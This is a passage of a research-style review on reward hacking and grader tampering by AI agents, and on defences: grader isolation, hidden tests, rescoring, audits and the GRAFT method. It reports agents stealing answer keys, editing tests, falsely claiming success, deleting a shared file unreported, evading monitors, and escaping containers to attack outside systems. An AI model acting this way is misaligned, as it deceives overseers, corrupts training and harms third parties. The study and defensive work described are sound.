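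Most of these cases, and several others in Rogero's review, are attempts to steal information from the grader, not to change its verdict. On BrowseComp, a web-research test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts to decode the answers and sixteen failures. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful repairs came from finding a known solution.

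In the most serious incident, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software-management system for more than two months, according to Rogero, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed when the system crashed in early July 2026, then withdrew the models' access, repaired the flaws and continued training. Days later, the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks.

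According to Faisal, there were roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. The agents were working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym and looking for ways to deceive its automatic scorer. These attempts were aimed at tampering, unlike the searches for answer keys.

Rogero concludes that OpenAI's training reinforced the models' cooperation in finding exploits. This would follow if the exploits raised their task scores, but gaining administrator control wouldn't raise the reward by itself. The incident is therefore good evidence that models can reach far beyond their task environment, but less clear evidence about which actions training reinforced.

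More capable models don't always cheat more often. Rogero compares three studies that disagree. Cursor found that cheating generally increased with capability, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench, another coding benchmark, found the same general pattern, but the exception was Claude models. SpecBench found that more capable models cheated less. The UK government's AI Security Institute thinks that training methods, including alignment training, matter as well as capability, according to The Decoder.

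Task difficulty also affects whether models cheat. In a 2026 benchmark by Thaman, some models that behaved well on standard tasks cheated on harder versions of them. This fits the worked example of the weight update, where tampering had its largest advantage when honest work failed.

### What the published rates count

Several groups published rates of cheating in 2026, but they counted different things. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives results from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested models on hacking exercises where they had to find hidden text within set limits. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on similar exercises for the security firm Dreadnode. The AI safety company Gray Swan tested agents on a wider range of ordinary tasks for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December.

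Two other collections come from everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined records of 8,600 real coding sessions. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers public complaints about AI agents.

| Source | What it examined | Result | What the result includes |
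|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 475 runs per model | 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus | Shortcuts that the rules banned or that went outside the task |
| Kouremetis | 22 models on 23 tasks | 37.1% of passes involved cheating | Online solutions, answer files, probing of the evaluation software |
| Gray Swan | 20 models in 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs | Tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task, crossing boundaries |
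| Zhang | 8,600 real sessions | About 2% severe cases for each of two behaviours | False claims of success, evasion of review |
| Reward Hacking in the Wild | 3,607 user reports | 45 reports of test tampering, 217 of reward hacking | Unverified complaints labelled by a language model |

Only the last row counts tampering separately, and its count can't be converted to a rate because nobody knows how many sessions the users had or how many cases they didn't report. A report can also have several labels. The other rows show how readily models take forbidden shortcuts, but changing the grader may account for only a small part of the total.

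In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran every scenario five times, so each model had about 125 runs and Astra cheated about once. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval for Opus 5.5 of 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the models that cheated least may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash, or xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%, is much too large for chance to explain.

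In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free space in a shared store of compiled software. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The agent met its target in a harmful way, but without altering the scorer. Rewriting a scorer would count equally towards the headline rate, so a developer can't use that rate to estimate how likely an agent is to corrupt a training signal.

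*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) made the distinction between tampering and gaming easier to measure. In its programming tasks, agents can cheat by hard-coding the answers to known tests or by editing the test files. Software detects edits to those files separately, while hidden tests and a language-model judge are used to detect cheating in general. Editing test files is only one clear form of tampering, though, and an agent could also change the program that runs the tests.

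Ward and colleagues note that the system cards for recent leading models, which are the developers' own reports, describe reward hacking. However, Kouremetis points out that the card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a near-perfect pass rate on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, without an audit for cheating. In Kouremetis's own tests, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

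### Confusion about the task

A model may break a rule because it misunderstood the rule. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra played chess against a strong program. The prompt said the test measured "your ability". Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own reasoning. Astra read the definition and did not use the engine in any of five games.

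The change is too large to be chance, and it supports Hoang's suggestion that a model trained to use tools may count them as part of its ability. But Astra never disclosed the engine in its final report, which is odd if it counted the engine as an ordinary tool. Using the engine was also not tampering, because Astra actually won the games and the recorded results were correct.

Confusion does not explain METR's clearest case well. After o3 planned to take the stored answer from the scorer, METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its actions were acceptable.

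AISI found that models, when asked afterwards, called their attempted cheating wrong less than half the time, and suggested that some may have misunderstood the rules. These later answers are only weak evidence of how the models reasoned at the time, because they are new outputs that may be mistaken or dishonest. In Thaman's benchmark, models explicitly justified the exploit in their written reasoning in 72% of cheating episodes, often presenting it as a legitimate solution.

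Models can also be wrong about the grader they are trying to satisfy. METR's agents often wrote code to read the answers to a set of programming problems, wrongly assuming that their environment contained them. METR counted these attempts as cheating because they looked like a habit from training, but admitted that the label was debatable. Forkast describes a test by the safety organisation Apollo in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to guess the evaluation's purpose but was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples.

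### Telling models not to cheat

If a model cheats because the prompt seems to invite it, an explicit instruction should help. METR tested this on a task where o3 had to make a training program run faster. It ran each version of the prompt 20 times and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Responses with a plan to cheat |
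|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Twenty runs per prompt are too few to tell whether any of these instructions had a small effect, because a difference of 10 percentage points has a standard error of about 14 points. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating.

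Kouremetis found a larger effect with stricter instructions. With the harshest prompt, which listed the prohibited acts and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, the average cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the evaluation software.

Four models cheated more often when Kouremetis told them not to. The 1,518 recorded attempts amount to one per model, task and prompt. Each model therefore made only 23 attempts with each prompt, so one or two extra cases of cheating could produce such an increase by chance.

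The contrast between METR's results and Hoang's also suggests that a precise rule may work better than a general request not to cheat. But the two involved different models, more than a year apart, and very different tasks. A rule can be precise only about methods its author has thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tests this directly by varying how much a prompt tells the agent about an exploit, including exploits the prompt doesn't anticipate.

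### Staged environments and real use

Researchers often make cheating easier in their experiments than it would be elsewhere. IBM's team planted loopholes, Ward and colleagues asked the model to supply its own test, and some of METR's tasks gave the agent full access to the scoring code. METR also considers it possible that models treat artificial tasks as puzzles where part of the challenge is finding an unconventional solution, particularly in cybersecurity tests, where the model is supposed to hack something.

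People who tried METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, so they had a reason to cheat. But METR knows of only one case of a person cheating the way the models did, which makes it unlikely that the tasks obviously invited such cheating. However, METR adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

Records of ordinary work, where nobody had set a trap, provide a better check on the objection. In Zhang's collection, agents sometimes reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it. One agent had to update a set of tests, deleted one that it couldn't convert, and announced that it had finished the conversion. If these sessions weren't part of training, deleting the test affected the user's check on the work but not the model's reward. The same behaviour would corrupt the training signal in a training environment whose grader ran the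 remaining tests.

The artificial setup of these experiments also matters less as evidence about training than about everyday use, because training environments are artificial too and, as Zhong and colleagues' audit suggests, often badly protected. An experiment with an exposed grader can therefore be quite similar to a careless training run.

### Cases that nobody caught

Published rates can also be too low. METR compared two ways of finding cheating in runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one, people checked unusually high scores by hand, and in the other, a language model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. Both methods found the same two cases. The language model also found two that the high-score check missed, and missed one that the check found.

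A standard estimate of the total number of cases multiplies the two methods' counts and divides by the number of cases both found, which gives 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. Together the methods found five, which suggests that both missed about one. But the estimate assumes that the two methods miss cases independently, and five cases are too few for a reliable figure. Both methods would probably miss a cheat that didn't raise the score and left no obvious sign in the transcript.

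Audits of other tests have found very different rates of cheating. Before Kouremetis's study, the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs, and another audit had found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of passes. The difference shows that a low rate is weak evidence that cheating is rare unless the individual attempts were examined thoroughly. It doesn't measure how much the earlier audits missed, because the studies covered different models and didn't all use the same denominator.

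Efroni's benchmark avoids part of this problem by planting exploits whose use the software can detect without a person or another model judging the agent's intentions. This makes it possible to count reliably how often agents use the planted exploits, but an agent that exploits a flaw the researchers didn't plant can still escape detection.

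## Protecting the grader and auditing the training run

Much of the tampering described in the previous section relied on access that developers could have withheld. On some tasks o3 could read the whole scoring program, and the model in Ward and colleagues' number puzzle supplied its own test. Developers can remove such access at each stage of a training step, from the stored label to the weight update. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from tests of already trained agents, but training uses the same kinds of grader to assign rewards.

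### Fixing the label and the output

Developers can finalize the labels, the reference answers used for grading, before the model produces any output. They store the labels where the model can't change them and record a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if the label does. Just before comparing the model's output with a label, the training program recomputes the label's hash and rejects the label if the hash doesn't match the recorded one. This protects against a model that overwrites a label and against people who revise one after reading the output. The model can still copy a label if it leaks.

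Hashing takes almost no compute, but it makes honest mistakes in the labels slower to correct. In *Signed RL Environments* (2026), Ghosh requires that a corrected task get a new version number and that its grader pass a new round of checks before use. Some labels can't exist in advance, such as next month's share price or a person's opinion of a reply. Those cases need other designs, such as scoring only unread answers or decoupled approval.

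Once the agent stops, software outside its container can copy the finished work to write-protected storage, and the grader then reads only the copy. A program that the agent leaves running therefore can't alter the graded files after submission. The grading software of the coding benchmark *sudo L7* (2026) also stops such programs, and it records the agent's changes without relying on the project's own version-control settings, which could hide an edit. In Ghosh's design, a separate program signs every command before it takes effect, so an agent can't later remove the command from the record.

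Grading only a copy of the agent's files has two drawbacks. The copy omits everything else, such as a web server that the task asked the agent to start, and it preserves anything harmful in the files. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a program checks each proof. The agent submitted an invalid proof along with a setting that turned off the crucial part of the check. The grader ran in a separate environment, but it used the submitted files unchanged and awarded full marks.

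### Separating the grader from the agent's code

Zheng and colleagues studied 419 episodes of cheating on 178 tasks from three public benchmarks and estimated which forms of isolation would have made each episode impossible. Researchers had elicited some of the episodes.

| Measure, used alone | Exposed tasks on which it would have closed the route |
|---|---|
| A separate environment for the grader | 82–95%, depending on the route |
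| Hiding the grader's files until the agent finishes | Most of the leaks that a separate environment would close |
| An agent account without administrator rights | About half of the leaks and half of the changes to trusted files |
| Read-only task files | About a third of the changes to trusted files |
| Restrictions on system calls | 2% |
| No network access | 2% |

Blocking the network achieved little because nearly all of these exploits were local. No measure helped with graders that award a pass when something goes wrong, or with tests that accept bad work. The estimates are probably optimistic because Zheng and colleagues didn't rerun the agents, and an agent blocked from one exploit might have looked for another.

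A separate environment has a further weakness. To test a program, the grader usually has to run it, and the agent's code can then interfere with the tests from inside. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, cite a design with a separate grading container in which the strongest attacker still succeeded in 63% of attempts. Their own framework, SplitBench, also separates running the tests from judging the results:

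1. When the agent stops, software copies its permitted files into a fresh container.
2. A trusted program outside that container, called the Oracle, holds the expected answers. It sends in only the test inputs.
3. The agent's code runs on those inputs, and the container returns the outputs.
4. The Oracle compares the outputs with the expected answers and decides the grade.

One task is to write a feature that picks out every second letter of a text, so that "abcdef" gives "ace". Code that has taken over the container can report any output, but it passes only if it reports "ace", which was never in the container.

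Coding agents converted 180 of 202 existing tasks to this format for about $3,000 in total. At the same rate, converting 10,000 training tasks would cost about $167,000. The reviewing agents found faults in 173 of the 180 conversions before approving them. For 87 tasks, the converted grader still relies on the original test program to report whether old features work, and the agent's code could forge that report. The agents converted none of the tasks with a speed target, which is a serious gap because developers grade GPU kernels on speed and models have often made the timers give false readings.

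Houlamy and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 attack the converted tasks. It completed 307 attempts and passed 64 times without solving the task, but never through a flaw in SplitBench itself. In 47 cases it exploited weak tests inherited from the original benchmarks. One test, for example, checked only that a file contained the right number, so Claude wrote a file with every number below ten million. Another 12 passes relied on answers that were already public. In three, Claude's code faked the required feature, and the other two came from conversion errors. Claude had instructions not to try to escape its container, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the container would prevent an escape.

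### Hiding the tests and scoring again

Hidden tests prevent an agent from copying the expected answers or fitting its code to them. *sudo L7* copies the grading criteria into the container only after the agent's turn ends. Because many test suites are already public, *Multi-step SWE* (2026) adds altered versions to its graders. For instance, it changes the balances in test cases for the Ethereum blockchain, which changes the correct outputs.

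Hiding tests leaves an honest agent with less to check its work against. Hidden tests also become less secret during training, because each reward reveals a little about them, and over thousands of updates the model can fit their quirks. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents improve other AI systems, avoids this by scoring each final system once and returning no feedback. A developer can do the same with a separate final test, but not with the reward, which is itself feedback.

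Keeping the grading code secret can also hide a weak test without fixing it. In Houlamy and colleagues' experiment, the attacker exploited weak tests in about 20% of completed attempts when it could read the grading code, and in about 10% when it had only a description of the system. The model's safeguards stopped more attempts in the second group, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Scoring the work again on a clean system catches forged result files, altered libraries and leftovers from earlier runs. The grader in *Multi-step SWE* rebuilds each program from its source code instead of using the compiled version that the agent left. Anyone who holds Ghosh's signed records can recompute a reward offline. Houlamy and colleagues tested rescoring on 71 attacks that had passed the original graders, and SplitBench rejected 55. On ordinary attempts, the two graders agreed in 98.7% of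 1,374 comparisons, so false alarms would be rare. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passed.

Rescoring every attempt roughly doubles the grading work, but rescoring a random sample can reveal a widespread problem. If 100 of a run's 100,000 attempts tamper successfully, rescoring 2% of attempts has a 13% chance of missing them all, and rescoring 5% has a 0.6% chance. The second grader must also differ from the first in whatever the attack exploits. The other 16 attacks passed both graders because they relied on weak tests or public answers.

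### Why the training record isn't enough

Developers can also compare the training reward with an independent measure of the same skill. At Poolside, the leak was discovered because scores jumped on one benchmark but not on others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a theoretical reason for needing such a measure. They study a grader that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, which they call accepted errors.

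A monitor that has only the record of outputs, rewards and weights can't detect whether the grader accepted wrong answers, however detailed that record is. If the grader accepts the same answers, training produces the same record whether all of those answers are correct or some are wrong. A monitor with some knowledge of the task can do better, as Moya and colleagues acknowledge, because it has information about correctness from outside the grader.

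They also work out when accepted errors multiply. In the simplest case, a prompt has one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, each with its own logit. Let p_G be the probability of the correct answer and p_H that of the accepted error. During training, the logarithm of their ratio, ln(p_H / p_G), changes at the rate

(1 − p_G − p_H) · (p_H − p_G)

If the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and the accepted error 10% of the time, the rate is 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.12, so the error becomes less likely relative to the correct answer. If the percentages are reversed, the error becomes relatively more likely at the same rate. Both answers earn the same reward, but the more common one receives more of the updates.

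A real network uses the same weights for both answers, so learning one can also make the other more likely, and the answer that is more common at first doesn't always become dominant. In simulations, correctness rose throughout when errors made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell throughout when they made up half. The reward rose in all three cases, so the reward curve alone would not have shown the declines in correctness.

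Moya and colleagues tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code, but the grader checked only the last two of the 12 resulting digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. The researchers first trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% failed the grader's check. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers on new problems, but only 2.2% were correct.

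They then added audits that revealed whether an accepted answer was correct. The training program used the audits to compute a second update that made the audited errors less likely. It removed any component of this update that would speed up or slow the growth of the reward. If acceptance keeps growing at the same rate while errors become rarer, correct answers must become more common. The model got 97.2% right when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% right when a random quarter were.

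This is strong evidence that partial audits can work, but the conditions were favourable. The audits were always right, and the errors were common and mostly of one kind, so a quarter of the answers contained plenty of examples. If tampering were rare and varied, the same audit would provide much less to learn from. Checking a quarter of the answers is also a lot of work, since in a run with 100,000 accepted answers, people or a better grader would have to check 25,000.

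### Dropping, penalising or repairing

When a monitor flags an attempt as tampering, the developer can drop it from the update, penalise it, or fix the environment so that the trick no longer works. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task. Eight are honest and score 0.6 each, and two involve tampering and score 1 each, but the monitor flags only one of them. The table shows how far each attempt's score is above or below the average, which determines the direction and strength of the update.

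| Response | Flagged tampering | Unnoticed tampering | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.32 | +0.32 | −0.08 |
| Drop the flagged attempt | No update | +0.36 | −0.04 |
| Penalise it with a score of 0 | −0.58 | +0.42 | +0.02 |
| Repair the grader so that both tricks earn 0 | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.12 |

Dropping or penalising the work a monitor flags reinforces undetected cheating more than doing nothing does. In six toy environments, Ward and colleagues found that models trained with either method still cheated, but almost entirely in ways the monitor couldn't detect. Penalising flagged work can therefore teach a model to hide its cheating. It also punishes honest work that the monitor flags by mistake, whereas dropping that work only wastes it.

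Fixing a flaw that only one trick exploits has the same effect as penalising that trick every time. A fix is better than a penalty when several tricks exploit the same flaw. In Ward and colleagues' number puzzle, for example, grading with a stored copy of the test would have defeated both the trivial tests and the removal of the integer check.

Repairing a grader takes more work, and it can break a task for honest agents. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) automates the repair with a loop. One model attacks the grader and another fixes it, with a check that the task is still solvable. Before release, Ghosh's graders must give full marks to honest solutions and zero to scripted cheats, and each newly discovered hole is used to write another scripted cheat. Patches may not be enough if the design is at fault. Houlamy and colleagues report that an automatic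 auditor, BenchJack, still found working exploits in two benchmarks after a round of patches. Repairing the grader also doesn't undo earlier updates to the model, so a developer may have to return to weights saved before the tampering began.

Sometimes the instructions need fixing too. In one of Ghosh's tasks, agents had to replace a leaked key without opening other services' secrets. Three Claude models broke this rule in 11 of 24 attempts, and checking only the final state would have missed most of these violations. When Ghosh restated the rule at the relevant step, the models broke it in 0 of 24 attempts. The experiment involved no training. Ghosh's company licenses more tasks of this kind. The permission to hack described in the previous section also changes the instructions, but it leaves the exploit in place.

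All these responses depend on detection. Zheng and colleagues' monitor used records from the surrounding infrastructure as well as the agent's transcript. It was right in 96% of the cases it decided, compared with 36% for a language model that read only the transcript. The full analysis cost $5 to $10 per run, so checking 100,000 attempts would cost at least $500,000. Planting exploits, as *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does, is a cheap way to estimate how much a monitor misses.

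### GRAFT

Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT (October 2026), uses the monitor to choose which weights to update and leaves the reward alone. The name stands for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning. It works like this:

1. The developers freeze the original model and add two small groups of new neurons to each layer, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter.
2. The model attempts tasks with both adapters switched on and earns the usual reward, even when it cheats.
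3. If the monitor doesn't flag an attempt, the program updates both adapters. If it does, the program updates only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. The program also trains the retain adapter by itself on "anchor" tasks, ideally ones where cheating is impossible.
5. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter.

The doubling compensates for the update that the retain adapter misses. Without it, flagged behaviour would receive weaker reinforcement, so the monitor would in effect become part of the reward, and training would favour tricks the monitor can't detect.

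In the number puzzle, Qwen3-8B learned to cheat by substituting trivial tests, and did so in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, it cheated in 1.6% of attempts, which was less than before reinforcement learning and far less than after training with the penalty. On a version of the puzzle where cheating was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had at the start. When the researchers updated both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so sending the updates to different adapters helped reduce cheating.

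The trick that the monitor couldn't see never became common during this training, probably in part because trivial tests already earned full reward, so removing the integer check couldn't raise it. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some of the toy environments the model used undetectable tricks throughout training and GRAFT still removed most of them.

Those environments used a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M. In one, it answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned extra reward for adding words like "actually" or "indeed". The monitor flagged "actually" but not "indeed". A model trained with a penalty learned to say "indeed" every time, while the GRAFT model used few such words after deletion. But the result can depend on which words the monitor misses. When the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable words in an arithmetic environment, the GRAFT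 model cheated about 60% of the time.

A third experiment trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating, with labels on only a fifth of the cheating ones. When tested on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat, the model never cheated, whereas the untrained model and a model trained only on honest sessions each cheated on about 30% of tasks. Without that prompt, most methods led to cheating on fewer than 5% of tasks, so the test could barely distinguish between them. Each method also had only one training run.

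GRAFT often produces a model that is worse at the task than one trained with a penalty. Useful skills can end up in the forget adapter, and if the full model cheats every time, there are no honest attempts to learn from. Without anchor tasks, performance fell almost to zero in two of the six toy environments. When cheating was possible in only half of the number puzzles, a prompt permitting it worked as well as GRAFT. The model also keeps cheating during training, which is acceptable in a number puzzle but not if cheating involves breaking into other computers.

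Developers still need an independent measure to choose between such methods. Ward and colleagues imagined a developer who sees only the training reward and the cheating the monitor detects, and picks the model with the best combination of the two. Among the models not trained with GRAFT, this developer would choose the one trained with a penalty, which actually cheated in 28% of attempts.

### Current practice

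Developers' documents from 2026 describe both hardened environments and monitoring. The Qwen Team, for example, used validated test scripts and automatic review of attempts, as described earlier. A system card from Anthropic has separate sections on monitoring behaviour during training and on tests for reward hacking. Separating them is sensible because a test of the finished model can't show which actions training reinforced.

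Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. It did find lesser misconduct, aimed at completing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, a figure that excludes anything the monitors missed. Anthropic also reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but an agent could find a hidden answer the same way.

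### Whether isolation can keep pace

Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption of the reward process to keep working as agents become more capable. They point out that any realistic task needs a complicated mechanism to decide whether the agent has completed it, and that the agent may be able to influence this mechanism. The July 2026 incident supports their view. According to Houlamy and colleagues, the OpenAI agents used a known Linux kernel flaw to escape a container and take control of the host machine. A flaw of that kind would also defeat SplitBench.

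One reply is that imperfect defences can be enough if they make successful tampering too rare for training to reinforce. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of h, and a tampering attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If attempts succeed with probability s and the model makes them with probability p, the average push towards tampering is (s − h)p(1 − p), so tampering declines when s is less than h. If honest work earns 0.6, stopping half of the attempts is enough, but if it earns only 0.05, the defence has to stop more than 95% of them.

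This calculation treats all tampering as one behaviour, but the update strengthens the particular trick that worked. A trick that defeats the grader every time has s = 1 until somebody repairs the flaw, so the risk depends on how soon the model finds it. Good isolation can make discovery so rare that it probably never happens during a training run, and sample audits give developers a chance to repair a flaw before the trick becomes common.

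The reply is convincing for models that discover tricks by trial and error. It is much weaker for models that study their grader and plan an attack, because a more capable planner is more likely to succeed on its first attempt. The kind of planner that Everitt and colleagues analyse doesn't need any reinforcement to tamper. Developers who rely on isolation therefore have to keep testing it with attackers that are at least as capable as the model they are training and are allowed to attempt the escapes that Houlamy and colleagues ruled out.
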